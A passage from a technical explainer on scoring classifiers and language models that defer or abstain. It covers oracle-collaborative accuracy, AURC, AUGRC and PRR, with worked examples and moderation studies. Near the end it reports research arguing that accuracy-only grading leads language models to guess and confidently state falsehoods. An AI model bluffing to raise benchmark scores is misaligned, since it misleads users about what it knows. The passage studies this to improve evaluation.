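expected OC-Acc(α) = Acc + α(1 − Acc),

a straight line from the model's own accuracy up to 1. In the ten-case example, deferring three X-rays at random gives 0.79 on average, up from 0.70. The increase comes entirely from the oracle.

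A confidence score can be worse than random without its OC-Acc curve falling. If the classifier gave its highest confidence to its three wrong answers, OC-Acc would stay at 0.70 while the classifier deferred the seven right ones, then rise to 1 as it deferred the wrong ones. For any score, OC-Acc is at least the larger of Acc and α, and at most the smaller of Acc + α and 1.

A rising curve is therefore not evidence that a model's uncertainty estimates identify its mistakes. Malinin and colleagues tested automatic exam graders, one of which estimated uncertainty from dropout. Its correlation with the experts rose from 0.879 to 0.892 when the experts replaced the 10% of its grades with the highest uncertainty. The straight line for random replacement predicts 0.879 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.879) = 0.891, so replacing grades at random would have produced almost all of the improvement. Their own method,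 which trained the network to be uncertain about artificial candidates unlike the real ones, raised the correlation from 0.871 to 0.902, compared with an expected 0.884 for random replacement.

For OC-Acc, the equivalent check is to compare review efficiency with the model's error rate. Subtracting the random line from the identity gives the gain over random deferral, α × (RE(α) − (1 − Acc)), which is positive only if the deferred cases have a higher error rate than average. In the ten-case example at α = 0.3, the efficiency is 0.67 and the error rate is 0.30, so the gain is 0.11.

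In *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, Andersen and Maalej (2022) used the random line to decide when reviewing should stop. Their "moderated classifier" passes uncertain texts to a human whose decisions they treat as correct, and in the experiments these decisions are the data set's labels. Andersen and Maalej recommend stopping at the "saturation point", where the curve is furthest above the random line. For the ten cases, this point comes after three deferrals.

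They tested three neural networks on hate speech, film reviews and news topics. Moderation up to the saturation point raised the F1-score, which for these tasks amounts to accuracy, by 5.1 to 11.2%, to as much as 98 or 99%. It also needed up to 73.3% less review than random moderation. Random moderation is very inefficient, though, since moderators would have to read 80% of the texts to raise a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 98%.

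The saturation rule implicitly sets the cost of an error relative to the cost of a review. The gap above the random line stops growing when the next case to defer is no more likely to be wrong than the average case. Under Chow's rule, review is worthwhile as long as the probability of an error exceeds c, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. With a good score, stopping at saturation is therefore the same as setting c equal to the model's error rate. This implies that an error costs as much as 10 reviews for a model that is 90% accurate and as much as 100 for one that is 99% accurate, though nothing about the moderators or the texts justifies that difference.

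### Two descriptions of OC-AUROC

Accuracy depends on the threshold at which the model calls a comment toxic, and it can be high just because most comments are harmless. Kivlichan and colleagues therefore preferred a second measure, the oracle-collaborative AUROC. The ordinary AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment has a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

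To compute the oracle version, they send the comments with the highest review scores to the oracle, as before. They then vary the threshold for calling a comment toxic across all its values. At each threshold, the oracle corrects any mistakes among the comments it received. This has the same effect as moving every reviewed toxic comment to the top of the toxicity ranking and every reviewed harmless one to the bottom.

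Suppose two toxic comments have toxicity scores of 0.90 and 0.40, and three harmless ones have 0.55, 0.20 and 0.10. The toxic comment scores higher in five of the six pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment, so the AUROC is 0.83. The oracle can review one comment. If the model sends the one it is least certain about, at 0.55, the oracle moves it to the bottom of the ranking and the AUROC rises to 1. If the model sends the one with the highest score, 0.90, the AUROC stays at 0.83 because that comment was already at the top.

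Traub and colleagues describe the measure differently. In their account, the evaluator sets the errors of the deferred cases to zero and then computes a failure AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. (They write that errors become zero *above* a confidence threshold, but an oracle would receive the cases below it.)

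The two calculations can move in opposite directions. For the ten X-rays, the failure AUROC without review is 16/21, or 0.76. Suppose the oracle reviews the last three answers and fixes two mistakes, but the answers keep their low confidence scores. The only remaining error is in fourth place, and only three of the nine right answers rank above it, so the failure AUROC drops to 0.33. Under Kivlichan and colleagues' definition, a review can only improve the score or leave it unchanged. They explicitly use classification scores, so the results below are for ordinary AUROC after corrections.

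### The toxic comment experiment

Kivlichan and colleagues trained their models on comments that Wikipedia editors left on discussion pages between 2004 and 2015. They tested the models on other Wikipedia comments and, to imitate deployment, on comments from about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017. About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments were toxic, compared with about 2.5% of the news comments.

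All the models were versions of BERT, a language model from Google. The plain version produced a single toxicity probability. A second version used dropout with 10 passes per comment, and a third was an ensemble of 10 models. The fourth was SNGP, a modified network whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, and the fifth was an ensemble of SNGPs. The researchers trained each version twice, once with the standard cross-entropy loss and once with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples.

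They compared two ways of choosing comments for review. The common strategy sends moderators the comments with the highest p, the predicted probability that a comment is toxic. The alternative sends those with the highest p(1 − p), meaning those with p closest to 0.5. The share of comments sent for review ranged from 0.1% to 20%.

Choosing comments for review by uncertainty instead of toxicity raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points and OC-AUROC by about 0.01, but the advantage did not hold at every budget. On the news comments, with cross-entropy training, toxicity-based review became more efficient at a budget of 2%. On the Wikipedia comments, toxicity-based review gave a higher OC-Acc at budgets above 10%.

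The crossover may arise because the models' false alarms outnumbered the toxic comments they missed, an imbalance that Kivlichan and colleagues note. Toxicity-based review starts with the comments the model is most confident are toxic. The model is mostly right about these, so the review's efficiency starts low. As the budget grows, the review moves down towards p = 0.5 and finds the false alarms. Uncertainty-based review starts at 0.5 but spends about half its effort on comments just below it, where there are fewer errors. Since the models flagged a smaller share of the news comments, toxicity-based review reached the uncertain ones sooner.

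A 30-point difference in efficiency can correspond to a difference of only 0.01 in OC-AUROC, partly because efficiency applies only to the deferred comments. At a 1% budget, 30 more points of efficiency add only 0.3 points to OC-Acc. OC-AUROC also has little room to improve on the Wikipedia comments, because the models already had an AUROC of about 0.97 without any review.

The best model also depended on the measure. Dropout sometimes had the highest review efficiency but never the highest OC-AUROC. Ensembles did better on OC-AUROC because they separated toxic from harmless comments more accurately before any review, and their uncertainty estimates were good enough.

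Kivlichan and colleagues conclude that changing the review strategy improves the system much more than changing the model, but this depends on which of their two measures is used. On Wikipedia comments, changing the review strategy did improve OC-AUROC much more. But switching from cross-entropy to focal loss raised OC-Acc as much as letting moderators review 10% of the comments.

### Rare classes and small budgets

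The accuracies behind these results show two limits of OC-Acc.

On the news comments, the five models trained with cross-entropy had accuracies between 0.9625 and 0.9671. If about 2.5% of those comments are toxic, a program that labels every comment "not toxic" has an accuracy of about 0.975, higher than all five. Even if the oracle reviewed only errors, a review budget of 0.5% would raise the best model's accuracy only to 0.9721. The plain model would need a budget of at least 1.2%, all of it used on errors, to match the program that labels every comment "not toxic".

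Accuracy also obscures how poorly the models performed on the new comments. The plain model's accuracy rose from 0.923 on Wikipedia to 0.963 on the news sites, largely because toxic comments were rarer there, while its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.78. (Kivlichan and colleagues at one point call toxic comments "slightly less rare" on the news sites, which contradicts their own counts.) OC-AUROC avoids this problem, because a program that gives every comment the same score has an AUROC of 0.5.

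The other limit follows from the identity. Review efficiency cannot exceed 1, so a budget of α adds at most α to accuracy. On the news comments, the plain model had an accuracy of 0.9795 with focal loss and 0.9628 with cross-entropy, a gap of 1.7 points. At a 0.5% budget, the oracle can add at most half a point, so the cross-entropy model would still be less accurate after review, even if its review score were perfect and the focal-loss model's were useless.

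A less accurate model overtakes a more accurate one only if its advantage in review efficiency, multiplied by α, exceeds the difference in accuracy, so at very small budgets OC-Acc mostly measures the unassisted model's accuracy. At a 5% budget, an advantage of about 33 points would close the 1.7-point gap. Something similar happened in the experiment around that budget, where an SNGP ensemble trained with cross-entropy briefly had the highest OC-Acc, though models trained with focal loss led at smaller and larger budgets.

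The review budget limits OC-AUROC less when one class is rare. If 2.5% of comments are toxic, a 0.5% budget could cover a fifth of the toxic comments, and moving those from the bottom of the ranking to the top could raise the AUROC by up to 0.2.

### Plex and later use

In *PLEX*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied the measure, previously used in comment moderation, to a broad test of reliability. They evaluated Plex, a set of extensions to large pretrained models for images and text, on 40 data sets. They wrote that selective prediction had no standard metric, so they used both the oracle measures and accuracy–rejection curves. They used the oracle as a "proxy for human experts in order to automate evaluation".

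For images, Tran and colleagues reported OC-AUROC at a budget of 0.5%, or 250 reviews for ImageNet's 50,000 test images. The smallest Plex model, with 22 million parameters, scored 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.986 on CIFAR-10. The largest, with 325 million, scored 0.98 and 0.999. The results did not change at budgets of 1%, 2% or 5%. They suggest that these scores are the models' limit with an oracle in the loop, but this is doubtful because a large enough budget must bring any measure of this kind to 1.

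It is also unclear what these image scores measure. The ordinary AUROC compares two classes, but ImageNet has 1,000, and Tran and colleagues say that AUROC is not well-defined for more than two. The failure AUROC would be defined, since every answer is either right or wrong, but they report only 0.877 for the largest model on ImageNet without review. If they used the same confidence score for both, correcting the 0.5% of answers with the lowest confidence could raise that by less than one point, leaving it far below 0.98. The image figures are therefore not comparable with those for comment moderation.

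The language results are easier to interpret. Tran and colleagues used AUROC for two tasks with two classes each, detecting toxic comments and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used accuracy for identifying what a chatbot user wants, a task with many possible answers. They compared eight methods by rank. Larger models almost always did better with the oracle. Dropout ranked best on toxic comments, while a compute-heavy ensemble usually ranked best on the other two tasks.

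To evaluate models that diagnose eye disease from retinal scans, they used accuracy–rejection curves without an oracle, and found a problem that OC-Acc would have obscured. When models trained on scans from the United States were tested on scans from India, taken with different equipment, every model's curve fell over part of its range. OC-Acc computed from the same answers could only have risen more slowly, which is much harder to notice on a plot.

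Traub and colleagues report that the 2023 paper on ViT-22B, a Google image model with 22 billion parameters, also gave an oracle-collaborative AUC at a 0.5% budget. They criticise the measure for having the same weaknesses as the failure AUROC, chiefly that it does not account for the classifier's accuracy. This objection applies to the version they describe, but the version for comment moderation depends heavily on how well the model classifies, which is why the ensembles beat dropout.

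Two medical studies from 2026 are more cautious and do not count deferred cases as correct. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) defers the least confident predictions and reports the error rate only among those it keeps. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) sends deferred images to a separate pathway for radiologists, but it also reports generalized risk, which is exactly 1 − OC-Acc. A generalized risk of 0.10 and an OC-Acc of 0.90 describe the same ten X-rays, but generalized risk measures the errors the classifier let through, while OC-Acc is calculated by counting every deferred case as correct.

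## Which single number should summarise the curve?

A study that tests 13 confidence scores on six data sets has 78 curves to report, and many of them will cross. Researchers therefore usually reduce each curve to one number. Several such numbers are in use and can rank the same classifiers differently, mainly because they give different weight to confident errors.

### Areas under the risk–coverage curve

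The most common choice is the AURC, the average selective risk over all coverages. Lower is better. In the ten-case example, selective risk is 0 at coverages of 10%, 20% and 30%, then 0.25, 0.20, 0.17, 0.14, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.30 at coverages from 40% to 100%, so the AURC is 0.153. Rejecting at random would give 0.30 on average, the classifier's overall error rate.

Franc and colleagues point out that the AURC estimates the expected selective risk when the target coverage is chosen uniformly at random.

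The AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking. To isolate the ranking, *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* introduced the excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of the perfect-ordering ceiling. For the ten cases, the ceiling has an AURC of 0.065, so the excess is 0.088. But the subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. On a large test set, a score that ranks at random has an excess AURC of about 0.09 if the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, and about 0.25 if it is wrong 30% of the time.

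Normalised AURC divides a classifier's excess AURC by that of a random ordering, so 0 is perfect and 1 is random. The ten-case classifier scores 0.376.

### AUGRC and the average OC-Acc

The AUGRC replaces selective risk with generalized risk, the share of all cases that the classifier answers wrongly. At a coverage of 1 − α, generalized risk equals 1 − OC-Acc(α), so averaging over all coverages gives

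AUGRC = 1 − (mean OC-Acc over all review budgets).

The ten cases have an AUGRC of 0.095 and a mean OC-Acc of 0.905. (These are areas with straight lines between the points. A plain average over the ten coverages gives an AUGRC of 0.110, but the difference disappears on large test sets.)

The AUGRC also follows from accuracy and failure AUROC alone. Draw two cases at random and use the confidence of the second as the threshold. Generalized risk at that threshold is the probability that the first case is wrong and has higher confidence than the second. Averaged over all thresholds, this probability is the AUGRC. The first case is wrong with probability 1 − acc, where acc is the accuracy with no rejections. There are then two possibilities:

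- The second case is right, with probability acc. The wrong case ranks above it with probability 1 − failure AUROC.
- The second case is also wrong, with probability 1 − acc. Either one is equally likely to rank higher.

Adding them up gives the formula that Traub and colleagues derive with integrals:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

The ten cases have a failure AUROC of 16/21, so their AUGRC is 5/21 × 0.7 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3² = 0.050 + 0.045 = 0.095. The 0.045 would remain even with a perfect ordering, and the 0.050 comes from ranking mistakes. (Traub and colleagues describe the AUGRC as the probability that two random cases are both wrong, or that one is wrong and more confident than the other. That probability is actually twice the AUGRC, because either case can be the one drawn first.)

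Readers can therefore calculate the AUGRC for any paper that reports accuracy and failure AUROC. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared five confidence scores for one image network with 92.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The failure AUROC was 0.923 for the highest class probability and 0.822 for a score that measured how far an image's internal features lay from the average for its predicted class. The formula gives AUGRCs of 0.0076 and 0.0142. With a perfect reviewer and a review budget picked at random, about 8 errors per 1,000 images would get through with the first score and 14 with the second.

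### PRR is failure AUROC on another scale

In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) wanted to compare how well models with different error rates detect their own mistakes. An existing measure, the area under the precision–recall curve for detecting errors, tends to rise simply because a model makes more errors. By this measure, their single networks scored 48% on CIFAR-10, where they misclassified 8% of images, and 78% on the harder TinyImageNet, where they misclassified 42%.

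They used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) instead. To compute it, the evaluator replaces rejected predictions with an oracle's and plots the remaining error rate against the rejection rate, which gives a mirror image of the generalized-risk curve. The PRR is the area between this curve and the line for random rejection, divided by the area between the perfect-ordering curve and the same line. CIFAR-10 had the higher PRR, at 85% compared with 71%.

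The formula for AUGRC shows what the ratio measures. A random ordering has a failure AUROC of ½ and a perfect one has 1, so their AUGRCs are ½(1 − acc) and ½(1 − acc)². Subtracting gives the two areas:

- from random to perfect: ½ · acc · (1 − acc)
- from random to the actual score: (failure AUROC − ½) · acc · (1 − acc)

Accuracy cancels when one is divided by the other, leaving

PRR = 2 × failure AUROC − 1.

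For the ten cases, this is 2 × 16/21 − 1 = 0.524. When answers are either right or wrong, reporting both numbers adds no information, because each can be calculated from the other.

Malinin and colleagues describe the PRR as independent of classification performance. That is true of the formula, but a better classifier also makes different mistakes, which may be easier or harder to rank. In their experiments, an ensemble of 100 networks improved both accuracy and PRR on all three data sets.

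The table compares the ten-case classifier (A) with the alternative from the earlier comparison (B), which gets only six cases right but ranks its answers better.

| Measure | Better if | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | higher | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| AURC | lower | 0.153 | 0.129 |
| Excess AURC | lower | 0.088 | 0.017 |
| Normalised AURC | lower | 0.376 | 0.058 |
| Failure AUROC | higher | 0.762 | 0.958 |
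| PRR | higher | 0.524 | 0.917 |
| AUGRC | lower | 0.095 | 0.090 |

B does better on every measure except accuracy, but by very different margins. Its PRR is far higher because the PRR doesn't count B's extra error. Its AUGRC is only 0.005 lower because the extra error cancels most of the benefit of better ranking.

### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a summary of the whole curve. It should depend on both accuracy and ranking. It should improve when either improves and the other stays the same. Its treatment of ranking should be easy to interpret in terms of the number of swaps between the actual order and the perfect one. It should work with any confidence score, and it should allow measures of error other than right or wrong.

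Traub and colleagues find that AURC fails the second and third requirements, and that failure AUROC fails the first because it does not account for accuracy. They also show that an area measure combining precision and recall, proposed in the 2021 Shifts benchmark, fails the second requirement. Even with perfect ordering, it falls as accuracy rises above 56%. By their formula, a classifier that is right 56% of the time scores 0.71 and one that is always right scores 0.61. AUGRC is the only measure they assess that meets all five requirements, although the requirements and the measure come from the same paper.

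AURC's trouble comes from dividing by the number of answers. If the classifier's t-th most confident answer out of N is wrong, it adds 1/t to selective risk when t cases remain, 1/(t + 1) when one more does, and so on. Its total contribution to the AURC is

(1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N) / N.

In the ten-case example, the errors in fourth, eighth and tenth place contribute 0.110, 0.034 and 0.010 to the AURC, so the fourth-place error accounts for more than two-thirds of the total. On a test set of 10,000 cases, an error in first place adds as much to the AURC as 14 errors in the middle of the ranking. In the AUGRC, an error adds the same 1/N at every coverage that includes it, so an error in first place counts as much as two in the middle.

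A single confident error can therefore affect the AURC more than accuracy and ranking do. Traub and colleagues illustrate this with three scores that each rank 20 predictions. The first two have the same accuracy and failure AUROC but different AURCs. The third has lower accuracy and failure AUROC than the first, but a better AURC.

Ten cases are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose classifier C has the same answers as A, except that its first error is its most confident answer instead of its fourth most confident. Classifier D gets only six cases right, the three it is most confident about and the three it is least confident about.

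| Measure | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.200 |

D is less accurate than C and ranks its answers no better than chance, but it has the lower AURC. C's AURC is worse than the 0.30 expected from ranking its answers at random, although its failure AUROC is better than chance.

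The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, where Traub and colleagues compared a network trained with an extra output for abstaining with one whose uncertainty came from repeated dropout passes. The network with the extra output had better accuracy and better ranking, but a worse AURC. It made 446 errors on the test set, and its AURC was worse because a handful of them were among its most confident answers. Traub and colleagues found that the images behind those few errors were highly ambiguous or had the wrong label. If the label is wrong, the classifier's confident answer may be right, but the AURC still counts it as an error and gives it the greatest weight.

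### How much does the choice change in practice?

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by AURC and by AUGRC on six image data sets, ranging from house numbers to microscope slides of tissue. They resampled each test set 500 times to check that the rankings were stable. The top three scores differed between the two measures on five of the six data sets.

Many of the changes in rank are between scores that are almost tied. On the house-number images, eight of the 13 scores have AUGRCs between 0.00338 and 0.00344, a difference of 6 undetected errors per 100,000 cases. In the rankings in the paper's appendix, which use the original test sets without resampling, the same score or tied scores come first under both measures on all six data sets. But some scores lower in the ranking move several places. The network with the extra output rises from eighth to third on CIFAR-10, and another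 score rises from seventh to second on a set of everyday photographs. A researcher who only wants the best score might choose the same one with either measure, but someone checking whether a new method beats an established one could reach opposite conclusions.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, when two models have the same accuracy, one has a lower risk–coverage curve at every coverage if and only if it has a higher ROC curve for separating right answers from wrong ones. AURC and failure AUROC can therefore rank two such models differently only if their curves cross.

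### The case for AURC

Generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage, so AURC and AUGRC differ only in how they weight coverages, and the choice between them depends largely on which coverages matter. AURC weights selective risk equally at every coverage, while AUGRC gives it nine times as much weight at 90% coverage as at 10%.

C and D show this. At coverages up to 30%, D makes no errors, while C gets its most confident answer wrong. At 40% they are equally accurate, and above that C is more accurate. D, which has the better AURC, is the better choice for someone who will act on only the three most confident answers.

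Selective risk is also the right quantity when rejected cases get no answer and users care about the answers they receive. Suppose a symptom checker answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 5 wrong. Its generalized risk is only 0.05, because the 5 errors are divided by all 100 questions, but its selective risk is 0.5, which is the chance that an answer a user receives is wrong. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk at a fixed threshold, for telling a patient how likely an accepted prediction is to be wrong. They object to averaging it over thresholds, arguing that it describes only cases the classifier has already accepted, whereas a benchmark should assess the system before anyone knows which cases those will be.

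That objection is convincing if reviewers will handle the rejected cases. It is weaker if the system will give no answer on those cases and nobody has chosen its coverage yet, because the average selective risk that Franc and colleagues describe is then a reasonable thing to measure. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* adds that coverage often determines the cost of running the system, so a measure built on the risk–coverage curve shows a trade-off that the ROC curve does not show. AUGRC shares this advantage, since it also uses coverage.

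### Estimating the area from a finite test set

A published AURC is an estimate from one test set. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out what it estimates. Let G be the share of all possible cases that have no higher confidence than a given case. The AURC for the whole population is then the average loss, with each case weighted by

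−ln(1 − G).

The weights average 1 and have no upper limit. A case in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, one at the edge of the top tenth has 2.3, and one at the edge of the top hundredth has 4.6. The matching weight for AUGRC is G, which never exceeds 1. An AURC estimate therefore depends heavily on a few very confident cases, which would differ in another sample.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual estimate still converges to the population value. Its error shrinks as √(ln n / n), where n is the number of test cases, only slightly slower than the 1/√n rate for ordinary accuracy. The weights are biased in small samples and least reliable for the most confident cases. To test the theory, the researchers split test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and compared the estimates with the value for the full set. The average error fell steadily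 as the batches grew.

They also tested SELE, a simpler formula that Franc and colleagues designed as a lower bound on AURC, for use in training. SELE underestimated AURC, doubling it usually overestimated AURC, and SELE's error did not reliably shrink with more data. This is expected because SELE weights errors in proportion to their rank, which makes it essentially the AUGRC. SELE can still be a good training target. Fine-tuning one network on CIFAR-10 gave an AURC of 0.045 with SELE, compared with 0.050 with the standard loss, and the more exact estimate did no better than SELE.

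A few cases can strongly affect the AURC. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) compared a single network with an average of two networks on 917 cell images. The single network made 31 errors and had an AURC of 0.0072 on the combined test results. Its most confident error came at a coverage of about 18%, where an error's weight is 1.7, so that image alone contributes about 1.7/917 = 0.0019, or a quarter of the AURC.

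### One name, several calculations

The Pap smear study also reports an AURC of 0.0045 for the same network. The researchers divided the images into five groups, tested on each group with a network trained on the others, and averaged the five AURCs to get this value. For the pair of networks, the average is 0.0022, and the AURC for all five groups combined is 0.0020. Using two networks therefore improves the AURC by 52% when the groups are averaged and by 72% when they are combined. The researchers prefer the averages because combining the groups mixes confidence scores from separately trained and calibrated networks.

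Their area calculation also differs from the usual one. They join the points with straight lines, start at a coverage of 1/n instead of 0, and divide the area by the width of the resulting coverage range. For the ten-case classifier, this gives 0.154, or 0.138 without the division. The simple average is 0.153.

Ties add more variation. If the ten-case classifier's last three answers tie, its AURC can range from 0.141 to 0.164, depending on their order in the file. Averaging over all orders, as Gogulapati does, gives 0.153. All these differences shrink on larger test sets, but on a small one they can exceed the gap between two competing methods.

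PRR varies more, because some papers compute it from a different curve. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* uses the original form, in which an oracle answers the rejected cases. It applies the ratio to both the error rate and the average distance between the predicted and true grades on an ordered scale. For distances, PRR is no longer a rescaled failure AUROC, because errors differ in size.

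In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, a study of programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) compute the PRR from the average quality of the retained outputs only. When answers are either right or wrong, this version equals 1 minus the normalised AURC so, like AURC, it is sensitive to confident errors. An evaluator might also stop the curve at 50% rejection, reasoning that few operators would reject more than half of their cases. The table shows these versions for A and C, averaged over the available rejection rates.

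| Version of PRR | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle answers rejected cases, all rejection rates | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Retained cases only, all rejection rates | 0.62 | −0.16 |
| Oracle answers rejected cases, up to 50% rejection | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Retained cases only, up to 50% rejection | 0.45 | 0.45 |

C's ranking is better than random in the original version but worse than random in the version for retained cases. With a cut-off at 50%, A and C score the same, because they differ only in the order of their four most confident answers, which they never reject.

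Kumar and colleagues found that one program's PRR fell below zero when they based its uncertainty on ten candidate graphs per sentence, and concluded that the uncertainty estimates were harmful. That may be right, but with their formula, a few poor outputs at the top of the ranking could make the PRR negative even if the rest of the ranking were useful.

### Choosing a number

An operator who already knows the coverage or the review budget can use the selective risk or OC-Acc at that point, rather than an area that averages in coverages they won't use. If the operator knows only a range, such as 5% to 20% rejection, the area over that range is more relevant than the full area. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for such cases.

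Failure AUROC is the easiest number to interpret when comparing how well different confidence scores identify the mistakes of one fixed classifier. The original PRR and AUGRC rank the scores in the same order, because the classifier's accuracy doesn't change. When the classifiers also differ, failure AUROC and PRR can favour one that makes many easily detected mistakes over one that makes few. AUGRC is then the better choice if a reliable reviewer will handle the rejected cases and nobody has set the review budget.

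AURC suits a system that gives no output for rejected cases, particularly if it may operate at low coverage. Anyone who reports it should also check the most confident errors, since there are usually few of them and some may be mistakes in the labels. If the outputs have degrees of quality, as translations and meaning graphs do, failure AUROC requires a cut-off between good and bad, but AURC, AUGRC and PRR work without one. A reported PRR needs a note on whether rejected outputs are replaced or dropped, and where the curve stops.

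## How are language models that abstain or hand over scored?

A language model can also answer, abstain or pass a case on, but its answers are text. Someone has to judge whether that text is right, whereas a pneumonia label can be checked against the one in the test set. A language model may also give no confidence score and just write that it doesn't know.

### Grading answers and refusals

A second language model usually grades each answer by comparing it with a reference. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues warn in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that such graders sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct. To see how much the grader matters, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues graded the same answers with two models in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). Their grades mostly matched on short answers. On long answers, one model found fewer errors,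 but both ranked the answers in much the same order of quality, so the comparison of confidence scores barely changed.

Long answers also need a rule for partial credit. Agnimo and colleagues had a model split each long answer into claims and check them against Wikipedia. The grade combined the share of claims that were supported with the number of supported claims, measured against a quota of 32. An answer therefore scores badly if it contains only one safe sentence or if its claims are invented.

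A model that abstains by saying so in its answer gives one point instead of an accuracy–rejection curve. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and writes "I don't know" for the other 20. Its coverage is 0.80 and its selective accuracy is 0.75, but we can't tell which answers it would drop next. A second model gives the same 80 answers but guesses on the last 20 and gets 5 of them right.

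| Measure | Abstains on 20 | Guesses on those 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with abstaining counted as wrong | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Selective accuracy | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| OC-Acc | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Average score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 0.00 | −0.40 |

Only ordinary accuracy favours the model that guesses.

Some benchmarks treat abstaining as the right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) mentions AbstentionBench (2025) as a test of models on unanswerable questions. In one of Agnimo and colleagues' four tasks, the questions are about things that don't exist, and a model scores 1 for rejecting the premise and 0 for accepting it. A model that refused every question would get full marks on such a test, so the score means little without the model's accuracy on answerable questions.

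"Not enough information" can also be an ordinary label. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims and can return this label with high confidence. The system treats abstaining as a separate outcome, for when its confidence in every label is too low. The paper found that accuracy differed only modestly across six language models, while withholding low-confidence answers reduced errors substantially.

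### Where the confidence comes from

Confidence scores for text have three common sources:

- Token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a probability. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. Averaging their logarithms instead avoids marking an answer down just for being long.
- Agreement between samples. The evaluator asks the same question several times and measures how often the answers have the same meaning.
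- The model's own statement. The evaluator asks it to give its confidence as a number.

All three work less well when a question has several good answers. *Why Don't You Know?* tested this with 539 questions, each in three versions. One version had a single right answer, one had several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one was too vague to answer without clarification. A model that names the Royalists once and the Parliamentarians the next time looks unsure, although it was right both times. Vague questions make a model look too sure, because it can settle on one reading and answer that confidently.

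Across five language models, the 16 scores in the study had average PRRs between 0.45 and 0.64 on the single-answer questions. Every score did worse on the version with several answers, and stated confidence fell furthest, from 0.61 to 0.26. With all three versions mixed together, the best score reached only 0.43. (The curves stop at 75% rejection, so these values aren't comparable with PRRs from full curves.)

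Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 scores on four tasks, using three small and fairly old models. No score was reliable across all the tasks and models. For a given model, the rankings of the scores on different tasks were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.09 to 0.13. When one of the models, Llama-2-13B, answered from supplied documents, answer length predicted unsupported statements better than any confidence score did, with a failure AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.69 for the best confidence score. About 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained an unsupported statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Word count is therefore probably a useful baseline for any new confidence score for long answers.

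### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading helps explain why language models still state falsehoods confidently, or "hallucinate". If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked used this kind of grading. The tenth grades chat replies from 1 to 10, and might still rate "I don't know" below a passable reply containing made-up details. Developers choose models and training methods by their benchmark scores, so in this account they select for guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of their paper, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

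The proposed remedy is to include a confidence target, t, in each question. The question tells the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If p is the chance of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above 0 exactly when p > t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle one, which is a slip.) This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t, except that the evaluator tells the model the cost.

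The same team tested the idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). They gave four leading models of the time 4,326 short factual questions. They then added a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. At first, the questions included nothing about scoring. The average scores with penalties of 0 and 1 are enough to work out how often each model was right, was wrong or abstained, to within about a percentage point.

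| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed many errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares about an accuracy leaderboard has a reason not to use it. With a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score, including GPT-5's, which went from 0.05 to 0.28.

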